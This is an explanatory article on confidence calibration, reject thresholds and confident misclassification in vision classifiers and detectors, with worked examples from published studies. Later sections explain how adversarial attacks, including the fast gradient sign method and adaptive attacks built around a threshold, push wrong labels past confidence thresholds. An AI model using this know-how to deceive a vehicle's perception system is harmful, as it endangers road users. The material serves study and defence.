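# Confident misclassification and low-confidence error in safety-critical perception

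## Confidence, calibration and thresholds in perception

A perception system is software that turns the output of cameras, radar or lidar (ranging by laser) into a description of what is there, such as a stop sign, a lorry or a person at the kerb. Most current systems use neural networks, which give each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. Later stages of the machine accept high-scoring answers and either discard low-scoring ones, check them against another sensor or pass them to a person. This works to the extent that wrong answers get low scores.

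A low-confidence error is a wrong label, or a missed object, whose score falls below the threshold at which the system acts. For example, a sign half hidden by a branch may be mislabelled as a speed-limit sign with a score of 0.45, and a system with a threshold of 0.9 will not act on it. A confident misclassification is a wrong label whose score is above the threshold, so the score doesn't distinguish it from a correct answer. Fog, glare, an unfamiliar object or deliberate changes to the image or scene can cause either kind of error. The difference hardly matters in a photo library, but in a car, a confident misclassification can affect braking before anyone has checked it.

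The idea that a recognition machine should be able to decline to classify an input is much older than today's neural networks. In work on machines that read printed characters, Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the best decision rule under those weights.

### From the camera frame to the brakes

Take a single camera frame, cropped to a road sign, and a classifier with three labels: stop sign, speed-limit sign, advertisement. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per label, the logit. Here the logits are 3, 1 and 0. Logits can have any size and sign, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

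confidence in label k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The three exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by this total gives shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier outputs "stop sign" with a confidence of 0.84.

Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 13, 11 and 10 would give the same shares. Softmax always divides a total of 1 among the listed labels, with no share for "none of these", so a picture of a horse trailer, which is not a listed label, still gets shares for stop sign, speed limit and advertisement.

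Engineers can also divide every logit by a fixed number, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the shares become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The label is still "stop sign", because dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest. But a system with an operating threshold of 0.8 accepts the answer at temperature 1 and declines it at temperature 2, although the picture, network and label are the same. A very high temperature pushes the confidence down towards one third, equivalent to a random guess among three labels, and a temperature near zero pushes it up towards 1. A confidence score therefore depends partly on the temperature setting, and somebody has to check it against the facts before basing a threshold on it.

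A car also needs an object detector to find the objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The detector predicts a large, fixed number of boxes, each with class probabilities and a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes, then a threshold removes boxes whose confidence is too low. The remaining boxes are the detected objects.

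In a common design that list goes to a tracker, which links boxes from one frame to the next and estimates how fast each object moves and in what direction. A planning stage compares the predicted paths with the car's own and brakes if they cross. A single missing box does little harm here, since the tracker can bridge a gap. A long run of them is another matter. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second the car covers about 0.46 metres per frame, so a pedestrian whose box stays under the threshold for ten frames is 4.6 metres closer before the tracker has anything to work with. (Designs vary, and some trackers use weak boxes to extend a track that already exists.)

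Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use braking as their motivating example. If the network cannot confidently tell whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on its other sensors. This works only if the network's confidence score is passed on to the braking decision and reflects how likely the network is to be right.

### Calibration

A confidence score is naturally read as the probability that an answer is correct, and calibration is how closely such scores match the share of answers that are actually correct. In Guo and colleagues' example, 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Perfect calibration means that scores match results in this way at every level of confidence.

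Finite data rarely contain enough answers to measure accuracy separately at every confidence level, so the standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers with similar confidence. ECE is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers. Eighty have a confidence near 0.95, and 72 of these are right, an accuracy of 0.90. The other twenty have a confidence near 0.60, and nine are right, an accuracy of 0.45. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, here 0.15.

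"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" changed how the field regarded softmax scores. On a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. The ECE was between 4 and 10% for most of the datasets and networks tested. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, and the paper offers an explanation without claiming causality. Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. Once the network labels nearly every training image correctly, the remaining way to lower the penalty is to raise its confidence. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images got worse, so the network became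 more accurate but less well calibrated.

Of the remedies, temperature scaling worked best on images. It uses held-out images with known labels to choose the single temperature that minimises the same penalty. A wrong answer at 0.99 may leave the right label with a probability of 0.01, which gives a penalty of 4.6, while a right label with a probability of 0.4 gives a penalty of only 0.9, so an overconfident network ends up with a temperature above 1. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predicted label. The method is still in ordinary use. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026), on the automatic sorting of cell images, describes it as a simple and effective remedy for overconfidence.

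A classifier can have a low ECE even if its scores don't help separate correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right on 95.1% of its images and gives every answer a score of 0.951 is perfectly calibrated, but its correct and wrong answers all have the same score.

### Chow's rule

In selective classification, a classifier may decline to answer when its score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and accuracy is measured on those images alone. Raising the threshold usually increases accuracy but reduces coverage. The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of a wrong answer and of declining to answer.

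If a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer 1 and a refusal c, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore refuse when p is below 1 − c, which is Chow's rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), which traces the subject back to 1957, states the rule in the same form. With c = 0.2, the classifier should answer only when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 then lead to the same decision, because the score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. In a car, c is the loss from the fallback, such as slowing down unnecessarily, consulting a second sensor or asking the driver to take over. If that loss is a tenth of the loss from a wrong label, the threshold is 0.9.

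The derivation of Chow's rule treats the score as the true probability of being right. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that the rule is not appropriate for scores estimated from data, which in practice means all scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already shown that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

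Hendrickx and colleagues also point out that using a single threshold for all inputs assumes confidence is equally well calibrated everywhere. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 images, 900 taken in daytime and 100 at night. It classifies 828 of the daytime images and 72 of the night images correctly, so its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. But 28% of its night classifications are wrong at that same confidence, and all of them pass a threshold chosen on the pooled data.

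The survey distinguishes ambiguity, where an image lies between two classes, from novelty, where it resembles nothing in the training data. A typical image classifier learns the borders between classes but not how common each kind of image was in training. Its score can reflect ambiguity, but an image unlike any in the training data may still lie far from every border and receive a high score. Detecting novelty therefore requires a separate check.

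### A calibrated model that is confidently wrong

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 road images. It gives 9,000 of them a confidence of 0.99 and gets 90 of these wrong. It gives the other 1,000 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 400 wrong. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups, at 99% and 60%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, which no real network achieves.

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Wrong | At a threshold of 0.9 |
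|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,000 | 8,910 | 90 | accepted |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | declined |

A threshold of 0.9 catches 400 of the 490 errors but also rejects 600 correct answers. If a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error, the total loss, measured in errors, falls from 490 to 190, of which 100 comes from refusals. The remaining 90 errors have the same score as 8,910 correct answers, so no threshold can separate them, and a threshold of 0.995 would reject every answer. Answers scored 0.99 are wrong one time in a hundred, as they should be, so there is no calibration error to correct.

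*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures this shortfall against an ideal ordering, in which every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. With 9,510 correct answers available, an ideal ordering could fill the 9,000 accepted places without error. The actual accuracy at that coverage is 99%, so the gap is one percentage point, equal to the 90 confident errors. The paper traces such gaps to inherently ambiguous images, models too weak for the task, confidence scores that rank answers in the wrong order, small samples, and a last group of causes that includes imperfect training and distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data the model meets in use).

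Calibration does little to change the order of answers by confidence. Any recalibration that maps higher scores to higher scores preserves that order, so at a given coverage the classifier accepts the same images as before. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two labels. For example, an image with logits 3, 2 and −9 has a confidence of 0.73, below the 0.79 of an image with logits 3, 1 and 1, but at temperature 2 the first has the higher confidence, 0.62 against 0.58. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the ECE of all three networks tested but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most, because the networks disagree on some of the images that each would get wrong with confidence.

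Recalibration is still useful when someone has fixed the threshold in advance. If the classifier in the example had reported 0.8 where it should have reported 0.6, a threshold of 0.75 would have accepted all 400 of the doubtful errors. After recalibration, the same threshold rejects them. Recalibration makes reported confidence match actual accuracy, which matters whenever people choose a threshold based on the accuracy it is supposed to represent.

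All of this holds for data like those used in the fitting. Rabanser and Papernot applied increasingly severe artificial corruptions to test photographs, and also tried a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied none of its training data. The gap widened as the test data differed more from the training data, and they write that selective classifiers become "over-confidently wrong". In the example, if a change of weather lowered accuracy in the upper group from 99% to 95% but left the scores unchanged, the number of confident errors would rise from 90 to 450.

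Deliberate attacks are an even more serious problem, because calibration describes how often a model is right on randomly drawn images, and an attacker does not choose images at random. If an attack raises the confidence of a wrong label to 0.99, that label passes the 0.9 threshold just as a correct one would. Suppose 100 such images are added to the 10,000. All of them are wrong and pass the threshold, yet accuracy in the upper group falls only from 99% to 97.9%. The ECE rises from zero to about one percentage point, so anyone monitoring that average would still see a well-calibrated model.

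### Declining and discarding

When a classifier declines to label an input, other software or a person can detect the refusal. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) applies a calibrated threshold to the identification of diatoms, the microscopic algae that biologists count in environmental monitoring. Specimens classified with confidence above the threshold go into the automatic tally, and the others go to a taxonomist. Operators can log and count the refusals, set an alarm on them, and find out afterwards what each specimen was.

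If a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.3 and the operating threshold is 0.5, the detector drops the box, and the tracker receives the same list it would have received for an empty road. The score is discarded with the box, so later components cannot take the detector's uncertainty into account.

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, trace the problem to detectors being built to attach a confidence to each box they output but none to the areas without boxes. The detector therefore gives no estimate of the probability that the road between two boxes is clear. The usual calibration of detectors also ignores these areas. If 70 of 100 boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct, the detector counts as calibrated at that score whether it missed no pedestrians in the same images or fifty.

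Conventional detectors do not supply the probability that a region of the image contains no object centres. Riedlinger and colleagues compute it by treating objects as random points scattered over the image, with a density that the network estimates for each pixel. Adding up the density over a region A gives the expected number of object centres there, Λ(A), and under the Poisson distribution the probability that the region contains none is exp(−Λ(A)). If the density over a patch of road adds up to 0.05, the patch is free of object centres with a probability of about 0.95, which a planner can compare with a limit. Riedlinger and colleagues report good calibration on image regions and detection performance comparable to standard architectures.

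Discarding a box amounts to deciding that no object is there. Chow's rule does not apply, because no fallback follows. Let M be the loss from a missed object, F the loss from a false alarm, and p the probability that the box is real. The expected loss is pM if the detector discards the box and (1 − p)F if it keeps it, so it should keep the box whenever p exceeds F / (F + M). A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for a shadow, the threshold for calibrated scores is 0.01. Real systems need care with thresholds this low, because needless braking also causes collisions and detectors produce many weak boxes. Instead of choosing a threshold by habit, developers can use methods such as conformal risk control, which sets it from held-out data to keep the expected error within a chosen limit.

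Raising the threshold therefore makes a selective classifier more cautious, because it declines more often and a fallback takes over, but makes a detector less cautious about missed objects, because it discards more detections of real objects. An engineer who assumes that both thresholds work the same way will adjust one of them in the wrong direction.

### Deliberate and benign errors

An error's confidence is separate from its cause, though discussions of perception failures often conflate the two by attributing confident errors to attacks and low-confidence errors to bad weather. An error counts as confident or not according to its score. A benign error is one that nobody caused on purpose, while an adversarial example is an input that somebody altered to make the model err. Benign and deliberate errors both occur at high and low confidence.

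The error on the sign behind the branch is benign and has a low confidence of 0.45. Guo and colleagues measured networks whose average confidence was well above their accuracy, which implies that confident benign errors are common too.

Attacks can also cause either confident misclassifications or low-confidence errors. In the earlier example of a stop sign with logits 3, 1 and 0, an attacker could alter the image until the speed-limit label wins. An attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change stops just past the decision boundary, say at logits of 1.9, 2.0 and 0. The label is now wrong, but its confidence is 0.49, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects it. If the attacker continues until the logits are 1, 6 and 0, the same wrong label has a confidence of 0.99 and passes. Against a detector, an attacker may only need to lower the score, without changing the label. If a pedestrian's box drops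 from 0.7 to 0.3 and the threshold lies between those scores, the detector discards the box.

If a confidence threshold removes most of the errors in a test on natural images, that is therefore weak evidence that it will work against attacks. A low confidence score also does not show that an input has not been attacked.

How far an attacker can steer the confidence score depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and can calculate for every pixel whether making it lighter or darker raises the wrong logit relative to the right one. By repeating this calculation and changing the image in small steps, the attacker can move the score towards any chosen value. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the output, or cannot even do that. If the output includes confidence scores, the attacker can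 try small changes and keep those that move the score in the right direction. If it includes only labels, each trial gives much less guidance, so the search takes more trials. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute network, run a white-box attack on it, and hope that the altered image also works on the original.

An attacker who knows the network does not necessarily know the defence. An adaptive attack is designed around the defence. If the defence is a confidence threshold of 0.9, the attacker may only need to keep altering the input until the network's confidence in the wrong class reaches 0.95. Attacks that stop as soon as the input crosses the decision boundary are therefore a weak test of such a defence.

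Road-vehicle standards divide perception errors by cause. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system doesn't perform well enough for the situation, as when a camera classifier misreads a sign in low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, including deliberate attacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in vehicles, including their training and test data. Misreading a snow-covered stop sign therefore falls under ISO 21448, while misreading one that somebody has altered to deceive the classifier raises questions under ISO/SAE 21434, although the classifier may give the same wrong label with the same confidence in both cases.

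## Ordinary mistakes of image classifiers

Anyone with labelled test images can measure how low a classifier's confidence is on benign errors by comparing its scores for wrong and right answers. The best-known measurements date from 2016 to 2022 and come from networks that are small by current standards, so their exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

### Confidence on wrong answers

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether a classifier's largest softmax probability could serve as a simple error detector. They trained three image classifiers in the usual way, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two on small colour photographs, with 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and 100 classes (CIFAR-100). They then compared the classifiers' confidence in right and wrong answers on new test images.

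| Test images | Answers that were wrong | Mean confidence of wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |

Confidence on the misclassified digits averaged 0.86, slightly higher than for the correctly labelled stop sign in the softmax example above. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught at most 28% of these errors, because the mean would be below 0.86 if more of them had scored under 0.5. The most accurate of the three classifiers also made the most confident mistakes.

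Right answers scored higher still. The last column gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, three right answers might score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong ones 0.80 and 0.50. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. On CIFAR-10, the right answer scored higher in 93% of pairs, although wrong answers scored 0.80 on average.

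AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are. When only one answer in twenty is wrong, even a good ranking puts many correct answers among the low scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also measured precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over thresholds that catch from a few of the errors to all of them. On CIFAR-10 it was 43%, compared with 5% for flagging answers at random. The score is a useful filter, but on average more than half of the flagged answers were correct.

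Later networks showed the same overconfidence. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 networks hardened against deliberate attack with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. Most of the ordinary networks were highly confident whether right or wrong, even on unaltered images. The hardened networks were less confident when they were wrong.

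### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Besides network size and the training penalty, Guo and colleagues linked this overconfidence to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training more stable. Adding it to a six-layer network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration.

Poor calibration is also linked to reduced use of weight decay, an extra penalty on large weights. By 2015 the best networks used about a tenth as much of it as earlier ones. In a 110-layer network, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes a network for accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose a setting with poorer calibration.

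A two-label example shows how fitting a temperature works. The classifier gives every held-out image a logit gap of 3, and hence a confidence of 0.95, but is right on only 80 images out of 100. The training penalty is 0.05 for each right answer and 3.05 for each wrong one, an average of 0.65. A temperature of 2 halves the gap to 1.5, which lowers the confidence to 0.82 and the average penalty to 0.501. A temperature of 3 is too high, giving a confidence of 0.73 and an average penalty of 0.513. The penalty is lowest at a temperature of 2.16, where the confidence equals the accuracy of 0.80.

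On real data the gaps differ from image to image, so a single temperature can only make the scores right on average. It still works well, both on CIFAR-100 and on other datasets. Guo and colleagues found that it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 4.6% to 0.8%, and of a network that identifies bird species from 9.2% to 1.9%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.5% to 1.9%. Finding the temperature took a fraction of a second.

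More flexible corrections did no better than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling recalculates each logit from all the logits, which for 100 classes means fitting 10,100 numbers to 5,000 held-out images. It overfitted those images and raised the ECE of the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 25.5%. When the researchers fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers came out nearly equal, so the result was almost the same as temperature scaling. A single multiplier could correct most of the overconfidence because it was similar across classes in these networks.

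### Blurred and noisy images

A temperature fitted on clear images may not suit unclear ones. In the two-label example, suppose blur reduces the accuracy from 80% to 60% but leaves the gap between the logits at 3. With the fitted temperature of 2.16, the confidence is still 0.80. Lowering it to 0.60 would require a temperature of 7.4, and choosing that temperature would require information about how blurred the image was.

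Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They applied 16 kinds of artificial corruption, such as Gaussian blur, to the test images at five intensities, which gave 80 damaged versions of each test set. They fitted the temperature on undamaged images, as a developer would before release. They also trained ten networks from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities, a method called an ensemble. The table gives the median ECE over the damaged versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions reached or exceeded.

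| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still beat no correction. But on a quarter of the damaged versions of CIFAR-10, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of at least 18 percentage points, even though the same correction gave a low ECE on clear images. A developer who checks calibration only on clear images will miss this gap.

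The ensemble performed best, particularly on ImageNet, because its members tend to disagree about corrupted images, which lowers the averaged confidence. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether size explained the result by training single networks with twice as many filters per layer, and found them no better calibrated under moderate or heavy corruption. Ten networks need ten times the computation for every image, which is a serious drawback in a vehicle, though five gave most of the benefit.

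### Clear photographs of familiar objects

Benign errors also occur on sharp, well-lit photographs of things the classifier has learned. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents a test set of 7,500 such photographs, all unaltered, called ImageNet-A. The researchers downloaded pictures of objects in 200 ImageNet classes from public websites and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class a probability above 0.15. They then checked the remaining pictures by eye and kept those that showed one object clearly.

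The dragonfly set began with 81,413 pictures. About one in nine (8,925) passed the automatic filter, though website users supplied the labels and some were surely wrong. The final set contains 80 of these pictures.

Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of normal photographs in these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, while the researchers put human accuracy at about 90%. ResNet-50's low score is unsurprising because the filter had removed the pictures that design classifies correctly. But DenseNet-121, a different design that was not used in the filtering, also scored 2.2%. The best network tested, a vision transformer (a later kind of network that compares patches of an image with one another), scored 28.2%. Networks of different designs therefore share many of their mistakes. This weakens the case for checking one network with another trained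 on the same photographs, and it limits the errors an ensemble can catch.

Many of the mistakes came from colour, texture or background. Classifiers had learned to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. In pictures of a swimming alligator, the label changed from frame to frame, and included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. A tracker can detect these changes in video, so such errors are easier to catch than those caused by a texture that misleads the classifier in every frame.

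ImageNet-A includes only images for which a classifier gave the correct class a low probability. The remaining probability could all go to one wrong label or be spread over many, so the dataset doesn't by itself show that these errors are confident. The 2.2% accuracy doesn't distinguish confident misclassifications from low-confidence errors.

### Unfamiliar objects and the far-from-data proof

The same researchers built a second set, ImageNet-O, to test confidence. It contains 2,000 photographs of objects from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so every label a classifier can choose is wrong. They kept only photographs that ResNet-50 labelled confidently, then mixed them with ordinary test images at a ratio of one to five and used low confidence to pick out the unfamiliar ones. This method did hardly better than random ordering, which has an average precision of 16.7% at that ratio. DenseNet-121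 achieved 16.1% and the best vision transformer 24.8%.

Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs for difficulty, so the result is not evidence of how common such objects are. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier found that confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images much better when the unfamiliar images were not selected for difficulty. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average confidence of 0.72, and the AUROC was 0.95. Their digit classifier did worse on typeset letters, with an average confidence of 0.92 and an AUROC of 0.85, and it gave random noise an average confidence of 0.91.

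*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical explanation for high confidence on noise. Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The paper proves that the confidence of such a network approaches 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

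1. For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. The logit for label k is then fₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ, where x is the list of pixel values, vₖ holds one weight per pixel and aₖ is a constant.
2. A finite network has finitely many such patterns, so they divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. The boundaries are flat and the regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves a region never enters it again.
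3. Now multiply the input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards along a straight line. It can pass through each region only once and there are finitely many of them, so beyond some value of α it stays in one region for good.
4. In that last region the logits are α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. The constants stop mattering as α grows, and the label with the largest vₖ·x leads every other label by a gap that grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns an ever larger gap into a confidence ever closer to 1.

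If there are two labels, with vₖ·x equal to 2 for one and 1 for the other, and no constants, the gap equals α. The confidence is then 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. The proof requires that no two labels have identical weights in the last region, a condition that a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate. Temperature scaling offers no protection, because a temperature of 2 halves the gap and doubling α restores it. A confidence threshold also fails, because increasing α can raise the confidence above it.

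The theorem does not directly apply to real images, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be scaled up without limit. To test how much of the effect remains, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which for CIFAR-10 typically took a factor of about 8, and then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. The problem therefore also occurs with valid images, though a camera on a road seldom produces anything like them.

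Changes to training can reduce the problem. In one experiment, researchers added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers to them. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the value for ten equally likely labels, and its accuracy on ordinary test images did not change. Its average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.33, but on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other objects in a similar style, it stayed at 0.76. An unfamiliar vehicle on a road is more like the CIFAR-100 photographs than like noise.

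### Errors caught and correct answers lost

The AUROC values from 2016 give a rough estimate of how well a threshold works on ordinary test images. The estimate assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers, suitably rescaled, form two bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold rejects 5% of the right answers. The results below are for 10,000 images of each kind.

| Test images | Errors | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Right answers rejected |
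|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 169 | about 143 (84%) | about 26 | about 490 |
| CIFAR-10 | 496 | about 333 (67%) | about 163 | about 475 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,070 | about 990 (48%) | about 1,080 | about 400 |

On CIFAR-10, the threshold reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 5.0% to 1.8%. If a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold also halves the total loss, from 496 to about 244, so it is well worth using. On CIFAR-100, where it is most needed, the threshold still accepts more than half of the errors, and about one accepted answer in eight is wrong.

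Hein and colleagues published measurements that can test the bell-curve assumption. They set thresholds that accept 95% of familiar test images and counted how many unfamiliar images the same thresholds reject. For a network trained on house numbers and shown CIFAR-100 photographs (AUROC 0.935), the bell curves predict that the threshold rejects 69% of the photographs, and it rejected 65%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers (AUROC 0.85), they predict 43%, but the threshold rejected 22%. The estimates in the table may therefore be too favourable, especially where the AUROC is low.

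The measured figures are also the better guide to how the network handles unfamiliar objects. Across four collections of images that the CIFAR-10 network had not learned to label, a threshold that rejected 5% of the familiar images rejected only 22 to 33% of the unfamiliar ones. The other 67 to 78% passed with a wrong label, because the network had no correct label to give them.

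## Adversarial images classified with high confidence

The errors in the previous section happened without an attacker. An attack can give a wrong label higher confidence than the correct label had before the attack.

In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with a confidence of 0.577 and the altered version "gibbon" with a confidence of 0.993. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would reject the correct label and accept the wrong one.

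### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes a single score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a pixel value and each w is a weight. A positive score means "gibbon" and a negative one "panda". The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. Changing xᵢ by ηᵢ moves the score by wᵢηᵢ, which is never more than ε|wᵢ|. To reach that maximum at every pixel, the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. The score then rises by

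ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and an ε of 0.01, the rise is 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.002 = 0.010. For n pixel values whose weights have an average absolute value of m, the rise is εmn, so it grows with n even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of GoogLeNet, has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in magnitude (an invented figure), an ε of 0.007 raises the score for gibbon relative to panda by 10.5. If panda was ahead by 4, with a confidence of 0.982, gibbon is now ahead by 6.5, with a confidence above 0.998.

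Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half push the score up and half push it down. With weights of equal size, they would typically move the score by only 0.03, about 390 times less than the attack does. Camera noise as strong as the attack is therefore nearly harmless, and random noise is a poor test of how a classifier handles attacks. Training on noisy images doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two digit classifiers with random noise as strong as their attack, and the attack still caused errors on 86.2% and 90.4% of the images, with an average confidence above 97%.

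A neural network is not linear, but a network of ReLU units behaves linearly as long as the same units stay on and off. For small changes, the slope of the training penalty with respect to each pixel can therefore take the place of the weight. The attack on the panda, the fast gradient sign method, calculates all these slopes in one backward pass through the network and sets

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the training penalty for the correct label and ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes. For a linear classifier with two labels, this is exactly the worst change of size ε. A classifier of this kind that separated handwritten threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% on attacked ones.

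Researchers had suspected that adversarial examples came from extreme non-linearity, which would put them in small, scattered pockets. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues took one digit image and varied ε along the attack direction. The logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the image stayed misclassified over wide ranges of ε. The logits became extreme at large values of ε, which is consistent with Hein and colleagues' proof about inputs far from the training data.

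### Error rates and the confidence of wrong answers

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked whole test sets and recorded the average confidence in the wrong answers. Units in a maxout network output the largest of several linear functions. RBF (radial basis function) networks give a high score only to inputs close to a stored centre.

| Classifier and images | ε | Answers that were wrong | Mean confidence of wrong answers |
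|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network trained on attacked images, MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The ordinary maxout network's wrong answers on attacked MNIST digits had an average confidence of 97.6%. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, at least 76% of those answers must pass a threshold of 0.9. That is at least about 6,800 confident misclassifications out of 10,000 attacked digits. The benign errors that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured on MNIST were much rarer and had a lower average confidence, 0.86.

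These changes are much larger than those to the panda. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and a person can see it. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this choice by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily. For ImageNet photographs, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of 63 to 69% for changes of 2 to 32 brightness levels. A larger change therefore adds few errors when the attack takes only one step.

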